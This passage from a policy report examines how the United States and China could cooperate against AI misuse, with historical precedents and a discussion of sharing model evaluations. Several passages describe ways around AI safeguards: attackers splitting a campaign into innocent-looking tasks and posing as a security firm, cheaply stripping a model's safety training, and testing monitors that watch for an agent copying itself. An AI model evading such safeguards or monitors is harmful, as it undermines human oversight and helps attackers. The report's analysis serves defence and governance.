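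Shortly before the May summit, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested in a written interview with Hass that such an arrangement could include non-binding safety guidelines, a limited exchange of information about attempted misuse, and emergency contacts. Chan thought none of these required broad trust or an end to competition. He suggested that, where interests overlap, the emergency contacts could help the governments coordinate their response to an attack.

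### Exchanging signs of misuse

Chan listed five kinds of information that the governments could exchange. The other two columns of the table below give examples of how each kind could help and what officials might hold back.

| Information | How it could help | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Show how users disguise a harmful request, for example as a safety test | Wording that still gets past a model's safeguards |
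| Outputs | Show whether the model gave any real help | The dangerous instructions themselves |
| Patterns of behaviour | Help another company recognise the same method | How the developer detected it |
| Suspected aims | Tell likely targets what to protect | Guesses about named people |
| Types of user | Show whether criminals or terrorists have taken up a method | Names, unless police make a separate request |

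The exchange would be most useful when one user spreads the work across several services. Suppose each of three developers investigates any account that makes five suspicious requests. Someone who makes four such requests to each developer's model will have made twelve without triggering an investigation. If the developers know the overall pattern, they can search for accounts that show part of it.

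Developers already have some of the necessary information. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It found that "orchestration", roughly how well the user organised AI to carry out the parts of an attack, mattered more in identifying high-risk users than technical skill, which no longer separated them from low-risk ones. A Chinese developer could look for this sign among its own users without learning who held the banned accounts.

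The two governments would have to agree on what counts as misuse. In February 2025, OpenAI said a Chinese security operation had built an AI tool to collect reports of anti-Chinese posts in Western countries (The Star, *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack*, 2025). American officials would call the tool misuse, while Chinese officials might apply that word to the posts. The two governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group, from one of its terrorism lists, but China still treats it as a terrorist organisation.

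The exchange should start with methods of misuse rather than users' names. A company that passed on its users' identities could expose a dissident to arrest and might also break privacy law. Officials who want to identify someone can make a police request that states the suspected crime and the evidence.

### Minimum safeguards

Chan's guidelines would set common restrictions on AI help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and would include shared definitions of high-risk uses. This is meant to prevent safety arbitrage, in which attackers turn to the laxer country's models. Either country could set stricter restrictions.

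A useful minimum standard would have to cover account monitoring as well as refusals. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the attackers split their work into small tasks that looked innocent and claimed to work for a legitimate security firm. A model that judges each request separately can miss this, so the developer also has to monitor what an account does over time. The two governments could agree to require this monitoring for models above a certain level of ability, along with identity checks for users who want the most dangerous functions.

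Governments can agree on non-binding guidelines quickly, but neither the United States nor China would have a remedy if the other's companies ignored them. Each could at least test the other's public models for compliance, since anyone with an account can query them. The guidelines would also leave gaps if developers in other countries did not follow them. Adoption by the two countries would still matter a great deal while they produce the most capable models.

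### Protecting weights and investigating suspects

Safeguards on a hosted model are of little use if someone steals the model's weights. A thief with enough computing power can run the model privately, where the developer cannot see the requests or close the account. Both governments therefore have a reason to require their developers to limit who can copy the weights and to watch for unusually large data transfers.

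The governments should be able to agree on general security rules of this kind. They are much less likely to exchange details of how a particular company protects its models, because each suspects the other of wanting to steal the models. If criminals stole a model, the developer's government could send the other a digital fingerprint of the files, so that hosting companies in both countries could find and remove copies. This would catch careless thieves, but a simple fingerprint would no longer match if the files were changed slightly.

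A related dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers and so gains some of that model's abilities without taking its weights. In July 2026 Bessent threatened sanctions and export restrictions over covert distillation on an industrial scale, according to Güldoğan's *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (2026). In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies used the technique. An agreement against theft by criminals has a better chance if it leaves this commercial dispute to other talks.

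When suspects or evidence are in both countries, the police can run parallel investigations. Each force gathers evidence and makes arrests on its own territory, and passes leads to the other. The United States and China have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal matters since 2001, but they have no extradition treaty, so each would usually prosecute the suspects it caught. Computer records can disappear within weeks, so the first request should be to preserve them, and the formal request for a copy can follow.

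### Open-weight models

Most of these measures depend on a company running the model. A developer that hosts its model can block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies that users run on their own computers. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

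Those who want limits on open release argue that it cannot be undone. If experts discover in March that a model published in January can help an amateur make a pathogen, the developer can do nothing about the copies already downloaded. A protocol to keep powerful models from terrorists would achieve little if terrorists could download one. Kimmel notes that critics of China cite the spread of its open-weight models as one of their objections to cooperation.

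Supporters reply that the same openness helps defenders. Hospitals can run a model without sending patients' records abroad, and researchers can examine it without the developer's permission. Companies in poorer countries can build on it without depending on an American supplier that might cut them off. Xiao pointed out that a Chinese open-source model helped contain the attack on Hugging Face. Supporters also note that criminals misuse closed models, and argue that the relevant risk is only the extra help an open model gives them beyond what they can already get.

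Open-source AI has support in both countries, so the dispute is not simply between the United States and China. Xi has presented China as a pioneer in building an open-source AI community, KPBS reported, and many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Bessent also says he supports open-source AI, and American companies release open-weight models too. Both countries would lose something if open release were limited, though China would probably see the limits as aimed mainly at its own industry.

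The case for open release depends on the model. It is strong when a model adds little to what is already available, as most do, but much weaker if tests show that the model gives amateurs substantial help with a weapon that could kill thousands, because later safeguards cannot undo the release. The two governments could agree to delay publication of the weights after such a result and leave other models unrestricted. For cyber risks, the developer could first offer the model to defenders, give them a few months to repair the flaws it finds, and then publish it.

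Even this narrower rule would be hard to apply, because the results of such tests are often uncertain and a company that delayed a release could lose customers to one that did not. But the governments would not have to settle the whole argument over open models before acting on the most dangerous ones.

### The 2015 undertaking on commercial cyber-theft

The United States and China have tried to limit harmful computer activity before. On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property through computer networks to give companies a competitive advantage. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* explains that this narrow agreement still let both governments steal the same information for other purposes, such as military planning, and that neither wanted to give up such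 spying.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, gives the best-known count of intrusions. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. FireEye identified 262 successful intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 affected networks of American organisations and 80 affected those of organisations elsewhere. Lawfare read the company's chart as showing 60 to 70 active intrusions a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 a month since autumn 2015.

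These monthly figures must count long intrusions more than once, since a single year at 60 a month would otherwise exceed the total of 262. The fall could therefore mean that hackers broke in less often, that victims removed them sooner, or both. FireEye saw only part of the activity, mainly through its customers and investigations, so the count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding.

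It is hard to credit the agreement with the decline in Chinese hacking, because FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye attributed it to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, the public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial cyber espionage, and in 2015 the administration was preparing sanctions. FireEye thought a further drop in activity before Xi's visit might have been meant to avoid embarrassment.

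The hacking continued, with 13 of the groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. But private security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise, according to *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report carried by Fortune. The break-ins may not have violated that promise, because an outsider often cannot tell whether stolen designs are for a company or an army. FireEye gave the example of navigation technology, which could serve either.

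By November 2018 American officials had changed their view. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was made, according to the Indian news site Firstpost. The next month the Justice Department charged two men with hacking technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggested that China might have made the promise for diplomatic advantage, without ever intending to give up cyber espionage entirely.

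The episode offers some evidence that a rival will act on information when ignoring it would have consequences. Shortly before the 2015 summit, while sanctions were still a threat, Chinese police reportedly arrested several hackers whom American officials had identified. The episode also suggests that a commitment on AI should describe acts rather than motives, because officials can more easily check whether a company closed an account after a warning than prove why someone copied a file.

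### Fentanyl

Cooperation on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that has caused most American overdose deaths in recent years, shows how suppliers can adapt to controls. China at first controlled 25 fentanyl-type drugs individually, so chemists could avoid the controls by slightly changing a molecule. China extended the controls to the whole class on 1 May 2019, after Xi discussed the problem with Trump.

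Police also worked together on individual cases. In 2017 American investigators gave Chinese police a lead that resulted in arrests and the seizure of about 12 kg of fentanyl. A court in the Chinese city of Xingtai convicted nine people in the case in November 2019, while American authorities pursued suspects connected to the same trade in the United States.

The 2019 controls sharply reduced direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States. But Chinese suppliers turned to selling precursor chemicals, from which Mexican criminal groups made the drug. Many of these chemicals have legal uses, and when a government restricts one, producers can often substitute another. The controls did not reduce the overall harm, and American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022, according to the US Centers for Disease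 Control and Prevention.

Users of AI could adapt in a similar way. If hosted models refuse dangerous requests, some users will turn to open-weight models and remove their safeguards. Governments can therefore judge a safeguard by whether attackers become less successful overall, as well as by how many requests one company blocks.

On 5 August 2022 China suspended counter-narcotics cooperation in response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which had nothing to do with fentanyl. It also suspended legal assistance in criminal matters, which parallel investigations of AI misuse would need. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the counter-narcotics work in November 2023, at the Woodside meeting that also led to the first AI talks, and a working group met in Beijing in January 2024. As part of the arrangement, the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute.

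China then imposed controls on three more fentanyl precursors from September 2024, and in November 2025 it began requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to North America. It took the second step after Trump agreed to halve a tariff he had imposed over fentanyl. American fentanyl deaths fell to about 48,000 in 2024, but treatment, wider use of an overdose antidote and changes in the drug supply may all have contributed, so the fall does not prove that cooperation worked.

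The United States needed China's help with fentanyl more than China needed American help, which gave China leverage. Misuse of AI threatens both countries, so it may give either side less leverage. The two governments could still suspend an exchange on AI misuse because of a dispute over Taiwan, even if both lost by it.

### American and Russian warnings about terrorism

American and Russian security services have exchanged terrorism warnings even when relations were poor. In three well-known cases, the receiving government responded very differently.

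In March 2011 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) told the FBI that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived near Boston, had adopted radical Islam and might travel to Russia to join underground groups. FBI agents questioned him and his parents, found no link to terrorism and closed the inquiry in June. The FBI asked the FSB for more information but received no reply. In April 2013 Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260.

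A review by the inspectors general of four American agencies later found that the Russians had withheld some information until after the bombing and that the FBI could have taken further steps. The warning named the right person but described a danger to Russia, not an attack on Boston. It also came more than two years before the bombing, so even a thorough investigation in 2011 might not have prevented the attack.

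In December 2017 the CIA gave Russia information about a planned attack in St Petersburg. The FSB detained seven suspected supporters of Islamic State, who it said had planned to attack the Kazan Cathedral and other places. Putin telephoned Trump on 17 December to thank him. The information was specific enough for police to act on at once, and the Russians could use it without accepting any American view of their policies.

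On 7 March 2024 the American embassy in Moscow warned the public that extremists planned to attack large gatherings, including concerts, and told Americans to avoid crowds for 48 hours. American officials said they had also passed the information to the Russian authorities. On 19 March Putin called such Western warnings blackmail, meant to frighten and destabilise Russian society. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow.

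American officials later told reporters that they had identified the hall as a possible target. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, said the information had been too general. Neither government has published the private warning, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. But Putin's public remarks show that suspicion of the United States affected how he, at least, regarded the warning.

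These cases don't show how often warnings work, because the services keep most of them secret and seldom announce those that lead nowhere. But they suggest that a warning about AI misuse, like a notice of an accident, should contain details the recipient can use without trusting the sender, such as how to detect a method a group is using against hospital software. The recipient also needs someone who will answer its questions, and the FBI had no one to do that in 2011.

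Under a rule known as the duty to warn, American intelligence agencies that learn of a planned killing or kidnapping must generally alert the intended victims. The rule applies regardless of how other governments behave. Washington and Beijing could each adopt a similar rule for AI-enabled attacks that threaten lives, and it could keep working if the formal dialogue broke down. The public part of the 2024 warning also reached people in Moscow without going through the Russian government.

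### When the attacker may work for the partner government

In all three terrorism cases, both governments regarded the attackers as enemies. Cooperation is much harder if one government suspects the other of protecting or directing the attacker.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used the company's Claude Code tool against roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and, over ten days, closed the accounts it identified, informed affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

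Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The Star noted that Anthropic did not name the targets or reveal how it had identified the group. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the report. He objected to accusations made without evidence and said China opposed hacking.

Outsiders could not confirm Anthropic's conclusion from what it published. FireEye described identifying hackers as a slow process of gathering clues, such as working hours and language settings, some of which an attacker can fake. Companies and governments often have good reason to keep their best evidence secret, because publishing it would show hackers how to avoid detection next time. A joint US–China body would probably have reached the same deadlock as the public exchange.

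The skill shown in an attack is also a less reliable clue to who is behind it than it once was. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that individuals and criminal groups now run campaigns that until recently would have needed many skilled people. According to the trade publication CyberScoop, the cases included a group of Chinese undergraduates producing tools that exploit software flaws. An investigator who saw only the attack might have taken them for a state team. Even when investigators correctly trace an attack to China, the government's role can remain unclear, since the groups FireEye tracked appeared to include officials, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

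In November, Bessent spoke about cyberattacks with "dangerous" Chinese models. The Reuters report of his interview, carried by AsiaOne, did not name the models or the attackers he had in mind. Attackers of any nationality can use Chinese models, especially if the weights are public, and in the 2025 case the model was American and the suspected users were Chinese. Officials should therefore establish separately who built the model, who used it and who gave the orders.

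The two governments are unlikely to do this together when a state may be involved. Elmgren and Koh would keep such cases out of the incident channel. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, doubted that China would welcome a discussion that drew attention to its spying, according to the Los Angeles Times. American officials would be just as reluctant to discuss their own operations.

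The two governments can still exchange general methods despite this suspicion. Companies already publish many of them, so a hostile government would gain little from receiving them officially. The governments can also still agree on minimum safeguards, because each wants to keep terrorists from using its models. These safeguards would not stop state espionage, since a government can usually get access to its own country's models without the public safeguards. Each government also has reasons to make developers protect their model weights, whatever the other does.

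Police cooperation would be possible only in some cases. Suppose an American developer finds that people in a Chinese city have used its model to try to break into hospitals in both countries. If they are ordinary criminals, the Chinese police have a strong reason to arrest them. If they are contractors for a Chinese intelligence service, they might learn of a detailed request, destroy evidence and change their methods. American officials could first help the hospitals fix their security flaws, then send Beijing a limited request about one account and wait to see what the police did with it.

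If Chinese police made an arrest, American officials would have a reason to share more in the next case of ordinary crime. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the police might lack evidence, be protecting the suspects or be following political orders to stop cooperating. In the meantime, American officials could keep sending defensive advice, as long as it contained nothing that would help the hackers if they read it.

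## Testing models and sharing safety techniques with a rival

If the two governments required stricter safeguards for the most capable models, they would need to measure capability using evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. If American and Chinese testers worked differently, the same model might need the stricter safeguards in one country but not in the other. Comparing tests could prevent this, but a tester who explains how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities may help a rival do the same with its own model.

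### Four risks of technical cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues asked what could go wrong when rivals cooperate on technical safety work, and identified four risks.

Cooperation can advance AI everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers like the ones they prefer, which tends to make it both safer and more useful. Cooperation can also help the rival more than the country that shares, which is a particular worry for whichever country is ahead. It can expose secrets from other fields, since researchers need to know a power grid's weaknesses to estimate what AI cyberattacks could do to it. A partner could also use its access for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software.

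The paper considers these risks in four areas of work: verification methods, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification methods confirm claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, and infrastructure is the software and computers that safety researchers use.

| Area | Advancing AI everywhere | Advancing the rival more | Exposing secrets | Opening for sabotage |
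|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely if the method only confirms a known claim | Unlikely, unless the method uncovers something new about a model | Developers may have to describe their chips, and inspectors may see a data centre's security | A hidden flaw could let a cheat pass the check |
| Protocols | Very unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides know the same things | Small if the wording stays general | No access to AI systems, but a state could tilt a standard towards its own firms |
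| Infrastructure | Possible, since tools for safety research have other uses | Smaller, since both sides can use it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Backdoors, or misuse of shared computing power |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, when developers chase a higher score | Possible, since some testing techniques also improve a model | High for cyberattacks, low for false or biased content | Joint tests may give access to models and test systems |

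Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas, verification methods and protocols, easier for rivals to cooperate on. A verification method can be limited to what both sides already know. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution was fixed in advance. Protocols are easier still in most respects, since experts can write down common knowledge without accessing each other's systems. The risk with protocols is more political. Bucknall and colleagues note complaints that China has promoted international telecommunications standards that favour its own companies, but they consider such abuse an exception.

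The paper places verification among the easier areas, but it is rating research on verification methods, much of which scientists can do in public. It suggests publishing the software and paying people who find flaws in it, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. Coe and Vaynman blame the rarity of arms control on inspections that reveal too much, and that problem would return once inspectors took a finished method into a rival's data centre.

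Parts of both infrastructure and evaluations are fairly safe to share. The British government's test software, *Inspect*, is already public, and so is Singapore's *Moonshot*. A shared computing centre is riskier because a partner could use it to train a harmful model. Rivals could compare tests for false or biased content without revealing much about their defences. The most sensitive part of evaluations is elicitation, the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their products.

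These ratings are expert judgements about risk. The paper doesn't measure the benefits of cooperation in each area, and it doesn't advise against working on the harder ones.

### Where Bessent's testing plan fits

Sputnik and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) both reported Bessent's November plan to exchange testing practices. The plan could fall on either side of the ranking, depending on what officials mean by "practices."

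American officials could describe a testing protocol, such as developers giving outside testers four weeks with a model before its release, without revealing much that could improve a Chinese model. But if an American tester shared an elicitation technique, such as how she got a model to complete a cyberattack it had failed at first, her Chinese colleagues could try it on their own models the same day.

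RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) advised much the same division before the dialogue existed. RAND thought it safer for the United States to discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting with China than technical matters. Some politicians are wary even of that. After the Beijing summit, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that talks on AI would probably involve intellectual property theft, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. Senator James Lankford supported the talks because the two countries lead in the technology. Blumenthal's fear has some basis if engineers discuss how to get better performance from a model, but much less if officials compare deadlines and reporting forms.

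If the two governments limit themselves to protocols, they could agree that developers should "test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities" and learn nothing from it. Differences in elicitation are also one of the most likely reasons American and Chinese testers would get different results. The testers could at least disclose how much effort they made, including the number of attempts, the hours of expert time and the kinds of tools the model could use. Each side would then know whether the other had tried hard, without learning its exact methods.

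### A ladder of exchange

The two sides can start with the least sensitive form of exchange and go further only if it proves useful:

1. **Published methods.** Each side publishes how it tests models, and the other reads and criticises it. This needs no agreement.
2. **The same public test, run at home.** The two sides agree on a set of tasks, the wording of the instructions and the rules for scoring. Each runs the test on its own computers and reports any problems with the test itself.
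3. **Shared results.** Each side also hands over its scores, and perhaps a record of which tasks the model solved.
4. **Joint testing.** Testers from both countries examine the same model together, with access to the system and to each other's tools.

On the second and third rungs, the two countries would do well to start with an open-weight model. Both teams can download identical files, so if the American team reports a score of 30% and the Chinese team 55%, the difference must come mainly from how they tested. After correcting for differences in method, they can compare scores on other models with more confidence.

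At the third rung, each government must decide whether to believe the other's numbers, since a government could test a model five times and report only the lowest score. Research on verification would help. Bucknall and colleagues recommend verifiable audits as one subject, because these let an outsider confirm that a reported result is accurate. They also cite early experiments with secure environments in which testers can run a model on test questions while keeping the questions private. Neither method is ready to settle a dispute between rival governments.

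Few American developers would accept the fourth rung. According to Semafor, the New York Times reported that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model. A Chinese developer would have similar reasons to deny American officials access to an unreleased model.

The lower levels of cooperation favour the United States in one respect, because many leading Chinese models have public weights and Americans can test them without asking. The strongest American models are closed, and several American developers do not offer their services in China. Chinese experts may therefore want something in return for comparing results, perhaps supervised access to an American model after its release.

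### What a difference in scores means

Suppose one model solves 30 of 100 tasks and another solves 40. An official might conclude that the second is more dangerous, but a different set of 100 similar tasks could have produced a different result. If the two models took separate sets of tasks, the 95% margin on the difference is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of tasks in each set. With these figures it is 1.96 × √(0.0021 + 0.0024), or about 13 percentage points. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between a 3-point lead for the first model and a 23-point lead for the second, so the gap may be chance. The testers would need about 170 tasks in each set to bring the margin down to 10 points, and about 690 to bring it down to 5.

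Testers can measure the difference between two models more precisely by giving both the same tasks and comparing the answers one by one. Suppose that both models solve 25 of the 100 tasks, the first solves another 5 that the second fails, and the second solves another 15 that the first fails. The scores are still 30% and 40%, but the margin of error on the difference falls to about 8.5 points, so chance is a less likely explanation for the gap. Two governments can't make this comparison if they exchange only total scores. If they worry about revealing which tasks a model can do, they could number the tasks at random and let a trusted third party match up the results.

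The margin covers only luck in the choice of tasks. Other differences can be as large:

- **Effort.** If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve about 66% of the tasks at least once in three tries. A team that allows three tries will report more than twice the score of a team that allows one.
- **Contamination.** A model may have seen some of the test in its training data. If it has seen 15 of the 100 tasks and solves all of them, and solves 30% of the other 85, its score will be about 40%. That alone would produce the gap between the two models above.
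- **Language.** CAISI, the American testing body, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Chinese team and an American team could each test its willingness to answer, both in their own language, and reach opposite conclusions.

Testers who don't speak a language well can miss a harmful answer or mistake an idiom for one. This is a good reason to cooperate, and Bucknall and colleagues expect cooperation to be especially useful for multilingual tests.

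A disagreement over the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much can depend on method. CAISI (2026) evaluated it in April and concluded that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek compared V4's reasoning and ability to carry out tasks with those of American models released roughly half a year earlier, while CAISI combined results from tests in several fields. A model that is six months behind in one field can be ten months behind in another, so both teams could be reporting honestly. If they ran each other's tests on the same weights, they would soon find out how much of the difference came from the choice of tasks.

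### Who could take part

CAISI is the obvious American participant and already studies Chinese models regularly. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* describes CAISI's earlier comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found the DeepSeek models much easier to hijack or jailbreak.

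Chinese officials may not see CAISI as a neutral partner. The same comparison measured how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, and the government plan behind it aims to secure American leadership in AI as well as to assess foreign models. Findings about safeguards would help both countries, but Beijing could dismiss them as part of a campaign against Chinese products. CAISI could avoid this in joint work by keeping technical safety results separate from findings on politics and market share.

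No single Chinese body does the same job as CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, brings together existing universities and institutes and represents them abroad. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs its own model tests. It also organised voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies initially signed. American officials would have to find out which bodies can speak for the Chinese government and which can do the technical work.

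Some Chinese organisations already test for the dangers that worry Americans. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published an evaluation of 18 models from several countries for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and models that copy themselves. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and found no model in the red. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory could not rule out that most also belonged there for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory develops models itself, so it was judging competitors, but the risks it chose were similar to those in American companies' safety policies.

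Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, worked with the laboratory on the framework behind these tests. It has since set up a public platform that monitors models from Chinese, American and European developers for risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control. American testers can already take the first step in cooperation by reading these results and checking some of them. Neither Concordia nor the laboratory is a regulator, so American officials should not treat their findings as the Chinese government's view.

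Joint testing happens mainly among countries on good terms. In July, CAISI (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute together examined the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, around the time of its release. Moonshot had planned to publish the model's weights within days. The two agencies found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills.

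The international network of AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024, has a wider membership. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers used the testing tools *Inspect* and *Moonshot* on an open-weight model from Meta, partly to see whether teams in different countries got the same results. In a later exercise led by Singapore, the members tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin, and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English.

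China could compare its results with the network's without joining it. A Chinese institute could run the same tasks on the same public models and publish its scores, and the members could reply. This would avoid a political argument over membership, which would need the consent of countries that have their own disputes with Beijing.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States has helped a rival with safety before. Permissive action links are devices that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in NATO countries, where the government feared that an ally's troops or a rogue officer might seize one. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as disastrous for Americans. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer,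 described the idea in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The United States also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when such transfers succeed, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it for this case. Ding argues that success depends on how complex the technology is, as well as on a government's wish to make its rival safer. If the technology is simple, the government can share the general idea and let the rival's engineers build their own version. With a complex technology, much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers learn it by working with people who already have it. Such close work could reveal secrets, so it depends on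 scientists in the two countries already trusting each other.

This would explain why later transfers were harder. Designers began building the locks deep inside the weapon, so an engineer could hardly explain the lock without discussing the weapon. In the 1990s, after several years of contact between their scientists, American laboratories worked with Russian ones on securing nuclear warheads. Chinese scientists had much weaker ties with the Americans and did not get comparable help.

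There are few cases of this kind, and scientific ties usually improve when political relations do, so it is hard to tell whether the science or the politics made the difference. It is also unclear how much the American explanation contributed to the locks that the Soviet Union eventually built. But Ding's distinction is useful for AI. A rule that two people must approve any copy of the model weights is simple, and a Chinese developer could adopt it from a one-page description. A system that monitors a model's internal workings for signs of deception is complex, and an American engineer might have to work alongside Chinese colleagues for months to adapt it to their model. She could hardly do so without learning how their model works and showing them something about her own.

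Tools for supervising models may be an exception. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could compare ways of testing the monitoring systems around a model without the risks of testing the model itself. For example, the two countries could give their monitors the same invented record of an AI agent's actions and compare which ones detected the agent's attempt to copy itself. Neither country would have to reveal its models. An intelligence service might still learn which actions a monitor fails to detect, so the two sides would do better to use monitors built for research than those that protect real systems.

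### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

The closest precedent for joint testing is a pair of nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were complying, but neither had ratified the treaty, and the American government suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

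The suspicion rested on how Americans measured Soviet explosions. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that they recorded seismic waves at distant stations and converted the strength of the waves into an estimate of the yield, the energy of the explosion. The formula had the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from earlier tests. The correction was necessary because the hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens the waves, so an explosion elsewhere looks larger than an equal one in Nevada. The Americans had seen this in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska. In 1977, however, a scientific panel recommended a correction for Soviet tests that was only about half what the seismic data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating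 them. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the American government's repeated claims between 1981 and 1990 that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

The countries could have found the right correction by exchanging the known yields of past tests. The treaty provided for this exchange only after ratification, and American senators hesitated to ratify it because they doubted the measurements.

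President Reagan wanted to use a different technique, CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Moscow preferred seismic measurement. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods at each other's test sites on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The White House said in August 1988 that the aim was a verification agreement that would allow both countries to ratify the treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions (Reagan Library, 1988).

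The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side measured both with its own on-site equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans because CORRTEX reportedly put the yield of their own bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that measurements from distant seismic stations, the method American officials had dismissed, showed the planned yield of 140 kilotons. The State Department maintained that the test had complied with the treaty.

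The experiment helped end the deadlock. The two governments agreed on new verification procedures, and on 25 September 1990 the US Senate unanimously approved ratification. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* gives much of the credit to the confidence the scientists developed while working together. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought meeting American nuclear physicists mattered more than any monitoring method. These contacts led to later cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories.

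van der Vink and Paine are less impressed. They argue that measurement was never the main obstacle, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the dispute to put off a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it works only at a site prepared in advance and so cannot detect a secret test. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a ban, but a senior Pentagon official said much the same after leaving the government in 1988. On this view, the experiment settled a technical question without touching the political one. A joint AI test could likewise establish how capable a model is while the governments continued to disagree about whether to restrict it.

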